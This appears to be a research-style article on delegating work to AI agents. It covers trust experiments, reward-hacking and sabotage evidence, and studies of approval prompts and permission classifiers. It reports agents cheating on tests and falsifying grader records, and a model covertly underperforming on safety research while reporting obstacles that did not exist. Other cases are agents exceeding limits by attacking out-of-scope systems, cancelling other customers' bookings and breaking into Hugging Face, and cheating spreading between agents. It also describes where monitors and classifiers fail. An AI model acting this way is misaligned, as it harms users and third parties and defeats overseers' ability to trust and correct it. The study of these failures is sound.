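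People sometimes react this way to machines too. Kormylo cites an experiment by Koehler and Gershoff in which people chose between two airbags. With one, a driver in a serious crash had a 2% chance of dying. With the other, the chance was 1%, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag itself would kill a driver who would otherwise have survived. Only 32.6% chose the second airbag, though it cut the risk of death almost in half. People seem to feel betrayed by an airbag that kills, even though it has no motives, because its purpose is to protect them. A company might feel the same way about an AI agent that deleted the backups it was put in charge of.

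Other delegation experiments had results similar to those of the investment game. Three studies in *Rise of the machines* (Candrian and Scherer, 2022) found that people preferred to delegate decisions to AI rather than to other people, especially when the decision could lead to a loss. Showing how the decision would be made increased delegation to humans but not to AI. This may be because openness reassures people about motives, which they worry about less with a machine.

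In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) had the same participants decide whether to delegate to a human agent and to an AI agent. Participants knew that both agents performed better than they did, yet they delegated too little to either. They were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf interpret the low delegation as a general wish to make one's own decisions. This gives some support to the idea that people dislike losing control, but that dislike can't easily explain why participants were less willing to delegate to the human, since they would lose control either way.

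### When people trust AI less

Many experiments have found the opposite preference. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) define algorithm aversion as preferring human forecasters or decision-makers to algorithms even though the algorithms generally do better. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) distinguishes between two possible reasons for this aversion. People may think the algorithm is less able, or they may dislike choosing an algorithm whatever its ability. She found neither kind of aversion when she asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions.

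The largest of the experiments with games did find less trust in AI. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), 2,905 people played five two-person games, including a trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In some cases ChatGPT made the partner's decision, though the partner still received the money. When players knew this, they trusted and cooperated less and made less generous offers. Their choices lowered the expected payoff by an average of 6%, ranging from 3% in the Prisoner's Dilemma to 10% in a game about dividing money. When players knew only that the decision might come from ChatGPT, they behaved much as they did with a human.

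This doesn't contradict the results of Delle Foglie and colleagues, because the players had different expectations. A machine that copies human choices is exactly as likely to be fair as a person. Nobody told Dvorak's players how often ChatGPT would be fair, and according to PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026), they expected it to be self-serving. They also chose only whether to trust, without naming a minimum probability, so players who thought fairness was unlikely would trust less even if they didn't mind being cheated by a machine.

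One of the five games, the coordination game, supports this reading. Players did well by making the same choice as their partner, and 64% picked the most common answer with a human partner, compared with 57% with ChatGPT. Doubt about what ChatGPT would pick can explain that drop, but betrayal can't, because neither partner could gain by cheating. Players who found AI decisions hard to predict also lost more across the five games overall.

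Whether people prefer an AI to a person depends as much on the person as on the AI. In the trust game, the person is a stranger who can gain $7 by cheating. At the other extreme, PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner* reports experiments in which people were more likely to follow investment advice from a romantic partner than from an AI. Their choice depended most on feeling that the adviser cared about them, and less on the adviser's ability to analyse the data. These findings are consistent, since people can prefer an AI to a stranger with a reason to cheat them and prefer someone who loves them to both. The experiments with strangers are the better guide for a company choosing between an AI agent and a contractor it has never met, but they may be of little use if the alternative is an engineer who has worked there for ten years.

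Preferences also depend on the task. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people relied more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from other people when they estimated numbers or forecast the popularity of songs. This preference was weaker when the alternative was their own judgement. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. An engineer who manages cloud systems may be similarly reluctant to let an agent manage the bill, although she is better placed to spot its mistakes.

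### Doubts about intention and doubts about capability

Castelfranchi and Falcone argued that people can rate the odds of a good outcome as low because they doubt the other party's ability or because they doubt its aims. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019) separated these doubts in an online experiment with 400 people and a simulated drone.

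The participants first watched the drone search for targets. In each round it could fly to one of two places that differed in weather and number of targets. A highly capable drone succeeded every time in clear weather and 66% of the time in a thunderstorm. A less capable one succeeded 66% of the time in clear weather and never in rain or storms. Xie and colleagues also varied the drone's intention, which they defined as its willingness to risk failure for more targets. Participants could let the drone choose the place or give up three points to choose themselves.

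People could mostly tell a drone's ability from its appetite for risk, rating the capable drones higher on ability and the risk-taking ones higher on risk. They then decided whether to trust the same drone with two new tasks, mapping and firefighting, without seeing how it did on either. Mapping required flying in similar weather but involved no choice between safe and risky places, while firefighting required a new skill but involved the same kind of risk. On a 100-point scale, ratings of the drone's ability shifted by 14 points from searching to mapping and by 17 from searching to firefighting. Ratings of its appetite for risk shifted by 22 and 16 points respectively. The differences are modest, but they suggest that people carry over what they have learned about ability and about aims separately.

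Participants who liked risk delegated more to a drone they thought was a risk-taker, and cautious participants delegated less to it. A principal could therefore reject a perfectly skilled agent because its priorities differ from hers. This worry is much milder than betrayal, since the drone had nothing to gain at anyone's expense. Most of the uncertainty about an AI agent that incurs cloud costs is also about differing priorities.

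Xie and colleagues told half the participants that another player was choosing where the drone went, although software always made the choices. These participants reported more trust and thought their partner's aims were closer to their own, but they rated its ability about the same and didn't delegate significantly more often. Across all the tasks, people's stated overall trust in the robot predicted their decisions less well on its own than when combined with their views of its ability and aims. Asking managers how much they trust an agent therefore can't replace observing which jobs they give it.

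### From a fixed choice to an open-ended task

In the trust game, the partner has two options, and both players can see the payments. A manager who hands the cloud bill to an agent can't list what it might do, and she doesn't know how harmful each mistake would be. To state her minimum acceptable probability, she would first have to decide what counts as a good outcome. She might say 80% while picturing a slow website as the worst case, and give a very different answer if she thought of the backups.

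Betrayal is also harder to define when an AI agent is given an open-ended task. A partner who takes $22 and leaves the other player with $8 knows what he is doing. An agent that signs a three-year commitment nobody had ruled out may have gone against the company's wishes, but it hasn't broken any agreement. These games can't show whether a principal would react to that as she would to a cheat, a faulty machine or bad luck.

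Most of the experiments also leave out the controls that make delegation tolerable. A player in a trust game can't ask what the partner is planning, stop the partner halfway or reverse the partner's decision. The investment game is closer to real delegation because people could drop the adviser after a bad round, but each round still involved only a single number. The measured premium for betrayal might shrink if people could step in, or it might remain, because a partner who is stopped halfway has still tried to cheat.

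The experiments show that people often require a lower chance of a good outcome to rely on a machine than to rely on a stranger who might cheat them. Whether this helps them depends on the true odds. The job described earlier could save a company $20,000 or cost it $180,000, so it is worth delegating only above a 90% chance of success. A manager who hates being cheated might demand 95% from a human contractor. If the contractor's real chance is 92%, she turns down an average gain of $4,000. With an AI agent that has the same 92% chance, she may feel no such reluctance and make the better decision. But if the agent's real chance is 85%, the company loses $10,000 on average by using it, and the reluctance she feels toward a contractor would have happened to prevent that loss.

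People may also raise their estimate of the odds because they want to delegate. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, studied this in two experiments with 5,639 participants. Each participant could choose between donating a mosquito net for one child and vitamin A for seven, or delegate the choice. In the first experiment, 17% of those offered an AI delegated to it, while 6.75% of those offered another person did so. In the second, with broader samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. Earlier studies had found that people object to machines making moral decisions, but those studies mostly asked about imaginary cases or other people's choices.

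Participants knew nothing about how the AI worked or how good it was, and those who delegated would never learn what it had chosen. In the second experiment, some decisions led to real donations and others were hypothetical. People who could delegate to the AI rated its ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. People who could delegate only to a person rated AI at 2.47 in both cases. Participants were assigned to groups at random, so facing a real decision must have raised the rating. The effect is small, but the AI was the same in both cases. Hüholt and Szech think that people convinced themselves the AI was better so that they could hand over the responsibility with a clear conscience.

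Feeling comfortable about delegating may be a warning sign. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that people were more willing to act unethically when they could leave it to a machine, especially if they didn't have to spell out what they wanted. A manager who would rather not know how an agent reaches its goal can likewise give it a vague one, such as "cut the bill by a fifth". She would do better to estimate how likely the agent is to succeed, using trial runs on a copy of the company's systems, before she has a bill she wants to cut.

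## Tests and incidents showing what agents do with discretion

Trial runs on a copy of a company's systems can show a manager how often an agent does damage, but not always whether it did so through lack of skill or by choice. An agent that deletes a backup may have mistaken it for unneeded files, or it may have recognised the backup and deleted it anyway to meet a savings target.

Much of the evidence on such choices concerns *reward hacking*, or cheating, in which an agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the work. The agent reaches the stated goal using a method the principal has forbidden, or would have forbidden if asked.

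### How often agents cheat

In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs. At the high end, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

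These models cheat at very different rates when they have the chance, but a rate alone doesn't show whether a model is more willing to cheat or less able to do the task without cheating. Suppose two models cheat whenever they get stuck and never otherwise. If one gets stuck in 5% of runs and the other in 60%, their cheating rates will be 5% and 60%, although both make the same choice when stuck.

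Gray Swan thinks the cheating rate should be very close to zero, because agents get chances to cheat many times a day. If each chance were independent, an agent that cheats 0.8% of the time would have a 55% probability of cheating at least once in 100 chances, and one that cheats 4.1% of the time would have a 98% probability. But test scenarios are designed to include an opportunity to cheat, and nobody knows how many of the 300 actions in a cloud-bill job would offer one as tempting.

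The rate also depends on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a similar test run by the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 again did well, but it cheated 11% of the time, nearly three times its rate on Gray Swan's test. The next most honest model cheated 39% of the time, and Grok 78%.

Tests differ in the shortcuts they offer agents and in how they detect when agents take them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses shortcuts that could come up in ordinary work, such as skipping a verification step. An agent cutting a cloud bill could similarly skip checking whether a database is idle. NIST, the American standards agency, warns that its figures show only the cases its review tool detected, and that the tool may have missed some.

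A model's rate can also be low because it recognises tests. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found more signs of this than in the previous version. That makes the 0.8% rate weaker evidence of how the model behaves in real work, though it doesn't prove that the model cheats more when it thinks nobody is testing it.

### Changing the instructions or the apparent purpose

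In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that it found cheating in all its capability tests. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in AISI's cybersecurity tests tried shortcuts, workarounds or prohibited actions despite clear rules.

Another AISI experiment comes closer to separating what an agent chooses to do from what it can do. AISI put GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity jobs, with no access to real systems, to see whether it would attack parties outside its assignment. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Skill may explain some of that difference, since a weaker model could attempt the attack and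 fail. But when AISI told Astra that anything not specifically listed was out of scope, it made these attacks substantially less often. The instruction didn't make Astra less able to attack, so the drop must come from its choices.

Astra may have misread a vague assignment in some runs, but in many others it recognised the limits in its written reasoning and then exceeded them.

OpenAI staff using GPT-6 Astra for safety research noticed it abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. One researcher made no progress for days, then progressed quickly with a different model. OpenAI followed up by keeping the work the same and changing its apparent purpose, and published the results in November 2026 as *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*.

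*OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese news site IT之家, describes how researchers made pairs of coding tasks with technically identical code. They changed only names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. They used a hidden checklist to measure how much of the work the model did.

Astra completed about 10% of the items in the safety version and 16% in the other, while GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference. Both versions needed the same skill, so a lack of skill can't explain Astra's gap. But it may well explain most of what Astra left undone, since Astra failed to complete about 90 of every 100 items in the safety version and about 84 in the other.

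Open refusals account for little of the six-point gap, which was still five points without them. The gap fell only to 4.7 points when OpenAI removed the runs in which Astra's reasoning stated an intention to quietly hold back. When OpenAI also removed every run whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt, 0.75 points remained. The doubts may have reduced Astra's effort, or something else about those runs may have caused both the doubts and the lower effort.

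Evidence from training also suggests that a lack of skill doesn't explain the gap. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. When researchers subtracted one set of training examples' effects from the finished model, the model completed more of the safety work and the gap disappeared. Further experiments didn't show that these examples alone were the cause.

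OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was holding back strategically, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, reports that adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. A manager who tells an agent to "be careful with the databases" could similarly get less work without hearing about it, though OpenAI tested this only on safety research.

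Most of these figures come from a test, but OpenAI also examined its staff's everyday use of its coding agent. Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to give less help without saying so in 0.25% of safety-related tasks and 0.11% of capabilities research tasks. These are probably underestimates, because in most of the sessions that first worried the researchers, Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to hold back.

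### How cheating spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. No agent, however skilled, could pass every test honestly, so cheating is a much clearer sign of choice here than in a test where a better programmer could have succeeded.

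Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When these copies worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could read their teammates' submissions from the previous round. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A teammate's cheat could have this effect by showing an agent a method, which adds to its skill, or by suggesting that the rule doesn't matter, which affects its choice. To separate the two, Vaid showed agents the same code with different labels. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the code's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Permission also mattered when there was no code to copy. When agents working alone saw only a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with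 4 of 68 agents in teams that saw neither this sentence nor any earlier work.

Seeing a way to cheat also made agents more likely to cheat. When lone agents saw a working cheat with no indication of where it came from, the number that cheated rose from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. In another test, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

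Other models responded to accepted cheats to different degrees:

| Model | No accepted cheat in view | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see a cheat that had been accepted, so it wasn't honest just because it couldn't work out how to cheat. This ranking may not hold elsewhere. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

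Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the problem.

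Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In a team experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% cheated after the same warning about a cheat the system had accepted.

The habit also carried over to new problems, though mainly within the same conversation. With no earlier work in view, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on their next problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively.

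A company that lets its agents read a log of earlier jobs should therefore check what counts as a success in that log. Suppose one agent met its savings target by deleting activity logs, and the job was recorded as "target met". Later agents might do the same, even if each had behaved well when tested alone. Vaid tested only programming problems, so we don't know whether this would happen with agents asked to cut a cloud bill.

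### The same agent on the same task

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent can act differently when it repeats a job under identical conditions. Vaid's experiments weren't designed to measure this variation, but they give some idea of it, because most of them ran each of 14 problems six times under the same conditions. A cheating rate of 50% could mean that the agent had an even chance of cheating on every run, or that it always cheated on seven of the problems and never on the others.

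One experiment avoids this difficulty because the agents all worked on the same problem. After seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% of the agents cheated. They were all copies of one model and had the same instructions, so skill can't explain why some cheated and others didn't.

For a principal, this makes a few clean trial runs weak evidence. An agent that cheats 14% of the time has a 64% chance of getting through three trials without cheating, and a 22% chance of getting through ten. The principal would need 20 trials for a 95% chance of catching it at least once. An agent that went wrong this often would fall short on the job that was worth delegating only above a 90% chance of success, but it would probably look perfect after three trials.

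Even Claude Opus 5.5's 84 honest runs don't prove that it never cheats. If the runs were independent, a model that cheats 3.5% of the time would complete 84 runs without cheating about one time in twenty.

### The gym waiting list

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported on a man named Andrew whose personal AI agent had exploited a gym's booking software. The agent was built with OpenClaw and ran on Anthropic's Claude, according to The Indian Express. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes how it first booked Andrew into classes further ahead than the gym allowed. Later, when he was fourth on a waiting list, he asked about moving up.

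According to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, the agent discovered that the software would let it cancel other customers' places. It cancelled the place of the person at the top of the list, which moved Andrew up to third. When he asked it to undo the change, it said it couldn't add the person back.

The agent clearly had the skill to do what Andrew wanted, but it used a method that he hadn't mentioned and didn't want. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), treats the case as an example of specification gaming, where an agent technically achieves an objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intention. But the agent was probably somewhat incompetent too. It described the cancellation as a test, and a careful tester would have checked whether a cancellation could be reversed before trying one on a real customer.

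Nobody ran the agent again with "don't affect other customers" in the request, so we don't know whether that instruction would have been enough, or how often the agent would have done the same without it. Andrew found out what had happened because the agent told him. If it had reported only that he was now third, he would have had little reason to suspect anything.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

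In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what they did and why. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a target program through one particular flaw. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. As a result, many of the agents, like Vaid's, had a task with no honest solution.

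OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 later took part in the attack.

The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. METR had AI software classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The software found an interest in the scoring in 97 of them and classified this as the main motive of about 60. For roughly 30, the main motive was to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Helping the other agents came up in the reasoning of 21. METR had little time to check these classifications, and the motives were often hard to tell apart.

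Many of the agents could already produce the expected answer. They kept looking for other methods because they believed a grader would read the record of their work and disqualify an answer obtained the wrong way. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so these agents could have cheated without the break-in.

Many agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task, so ignorance of the limits doesn't explain what they did. One of these agents carried on anyway, giving as its reasons "task impossible, peers doing it". Another agent concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. METR found no agent that alerted a person, and only three to six that considered doing so in their reasoning.

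This is strong evidence of choice, but the reasons for the choice remain uncertain because a model's written reasoning can omit what actually influenced it. METR's three investigators also had only six days at OpenAI to review about 1,300 very long records, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that its analysis was misleading.

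Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the records, apparently in small tests of ways to fool the grader.

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol with some of its usual safeguards off. Tens of thousands of agents were running at once, some for days, and many had impossible tasks. A single agent working on a company's cloud bill would face very different conditions.

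Neither incident shows how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because people hear about striking failures but rarely about uneventful jobs. Even a systematic collection, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, leaves out some of the cheating attempts that METR found, though it includes 18 cases from METR's own tests of models that companies had shared with it. Estimating a rate would also require a count of all the jobs the agents did.

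Tests built to provoke bad behaviour may exaggerate how often it occurs, but they can also miss failures that appear only in longer or more varied work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks, after limited use by staff had revealed failures that existing tests hadn't captured.

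## Experiments on approval prompts, plan review and automatic checking

A principal who can't find every bad choice in trial runs can still check the agent while it works. She can approve each action before it happens, approve the plan before the agent starts, or leave the checking to software. These methods differ in how much harm they prevent and how much of her time they take, and they can affect whether she delegates at all.

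People are much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its answers. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict how 20 high school students had done on a maths test, and paid a bonus for accuracy. Participants learned that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, then chose whether to use those forecasts or their own. Only 32% of those who had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged chose it, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% of those who could overrule 10 of the 20. Participants who could change the forecasts were also more accurate, because more of them relied on the model.

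The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In a second experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its output. The share rose to 71% when they could adjust the output by 10 or 5 percentiles, and to 68% when they could adjust it by 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can't correct a typical error of 17.5, so participants seem to have cared more about having some say in the result than about being able to correct it.

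This did no harm in the experiment, because the model's forecasts were better than most participants'. But the same preference could lead a manager to put an AI agent in charge of the cloud bill because she has an "approve" button, even if the button stops few dangerous actions.

### Where people want to be asked

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, the software behind the gym-booking agent. After each task, the students rated on a five-point scale how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting:

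| Task | Trust | Wish to approve |
|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them first, including one who had told it to send the email once it was written.

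Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that people regret what the agent did without permission even when it did the work well. Some of the students' discomfort with the email may have been about quality, since they rated it the least successful of the five tasks, at 3.70 against at least 4.30 for the others. The schedule is a clearer example. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file nobody asked for, although they generally thought the schedule was good.

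The researchers had classed the assignment check as the task with the highest stakes, because submitting the wrong file could lower a student's grade. But the agent only named a file, and the student could look at it before submitting anything. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people want to approve actions they can't undo and that other people will see. They add that the two tasks differed in too many ways to isolate the cause.

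On the cloud-bill job, an agent following this pattern would ask before signing a three-year commitment, but not before reading an invoice. The students' ratings show only when people want to be asked, not whether they would notice something wrong.

### How many dangerous actions people stop

An approval prompt is a request for a person to confirm an agent's action before the software carries it out. A permission classifier is a separate model that determines whether the action can go ahead without that confirmation. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares the two in the company's coding agent.

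Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

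The testers blocked the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) attributes the decline to reviewers' limited attention, some of which is used up by every request. A reviewer who gets five requests a day can read each one carefully, but one who gets 500 will be approving out of habit by the three-hundredth, so more prompts can make an agent less safe.

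Fatigue can't be the whole problem, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Part of the decline could come from differences between testers. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the dangerous prompt appeared, and people who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who read least.

In everyday use, developers now approve 97% of the agent's approval prompts, up from 93% earlier in the year. The high rate doesn't prove they are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97% of the requested actions were harmless.

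According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point turned approval prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the actions were approved automatically, a setting some users had chosen to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but didn't make clear how it would affect the files.

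Clearer prompts might help with those 31. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, but the file contains the raw invoice data. The user could not tell this from a prompt that shows only the next action.

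They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, each of whom made 12 decisions:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
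| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. With the summary, people blocked 10 more unsafe requests out of 120 than with the log, a difference that could be due to chance. People also became somewhat more likely to block harmless requests, so part of the improvement may have come from greater suspicion.

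Even the plainest prompt did more than three times as well in Hossain and colleagues' experiment as in Anthropic's, probably because half of the requests were unsafe and volunteers kept looking for the next one. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among dozens of ordinary ones. Real work is closer to Anthropic's experiment, so Hossain and colleagues' comparison between prompts is more useful than their percentages.

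The better prompts also require more attention. Approving all 300 actions in the cloud-bill job at 33 seconds each would take about two and three-quarter hours. The manager could more reasonably spend 33 seconds on each of the few actions she can't undo.

### Leaving the check to a classifier

Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and its rate stayed flat however long the session lasted. It stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. The other two numbers follow from these:

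| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, so some commands seem to have been hard for both. A company that adds routine human approval to a classifier may therefore gain very little.

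Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier post, explains how the check works. The software allows some actions automatically, such as reading a file. For most others, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't affect the decision. A fast first stage flags doubtful actions, and a slower second stage reasons about them. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software goes back to asking the user.

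This arrangement leaves most of the delegation intact, since the agent still chooses the means and the principal hears about the task only when it gets stuck. One of Anthropic's examples is similar to the cloud-bill job. Someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier blocked this because the role went far beyond the request.

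OpenAI introduced a similar check for its coding agent in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that takes the user's place in approving actions that would cross the boundary of the coding agent's restricted workspace. Anthropic has since made the classifier the default starting mode for interactive sessions, according to the company's *Choose a permission mode*.

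### How far to believe the comparison

Anthropic tested its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be chance, but it could be smaller in other conditions. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. A developer whose own database is at risk would probably read more carefully. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

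The commands were also clearly dangerous, which made them easier to judge than an agent deleting an old folder that happens to hold the only backup. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so the 937 blocks could include many near-repeats of the same decision.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.

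These users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and people who prefer manual approval may do riskier work. "Manual" approval also varies widely in practice, since 48% of command-line users had set rules that let nearly any command run without a prompt. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of classifier sessions, for example, serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all classifier sessions, making manual approval look slightly better.

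Outside organisations have tested parts of the system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran the classifier on artificial examples of harmful behaviour, and Anthropic used the results to improve it. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on a collection of examples that included a set Anthropic never saw. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to plant hostile instructions in the agent's reading material succeeded. This result is weaker evidence about the classifier, because only 0.09% of such attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without one.

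The software developer Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about planted instructions.

An independent test on harder cases gave much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests whose wording left the target or the scope unclear, such as asking the agent to clean up "stale" jobs when similar jobs belonged to other people. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. The permission system let through 81.0% of the unsafe ones and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones. Not every action went to the classifier. Of those that did, the classifier let through 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

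Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these rates directly with Anthropic's, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side in their test. They also tested a version that predates the improvements Anthropic reported in August. But open-ended tasks contain many requests whose scope is unclear, and in that respect the researchers' test is more like the cloud-bill job than a prompt with an obviously destructive command is.

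Anthropic's own earlier figures fall between the two. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger correctly but, like the agent, misjudged what the user had agreed to, treating something the user said as permission. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" wants a tidier set of code changes, but hasn't authorised the agent to overwrite the shared history.

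### Wrongly blocked work

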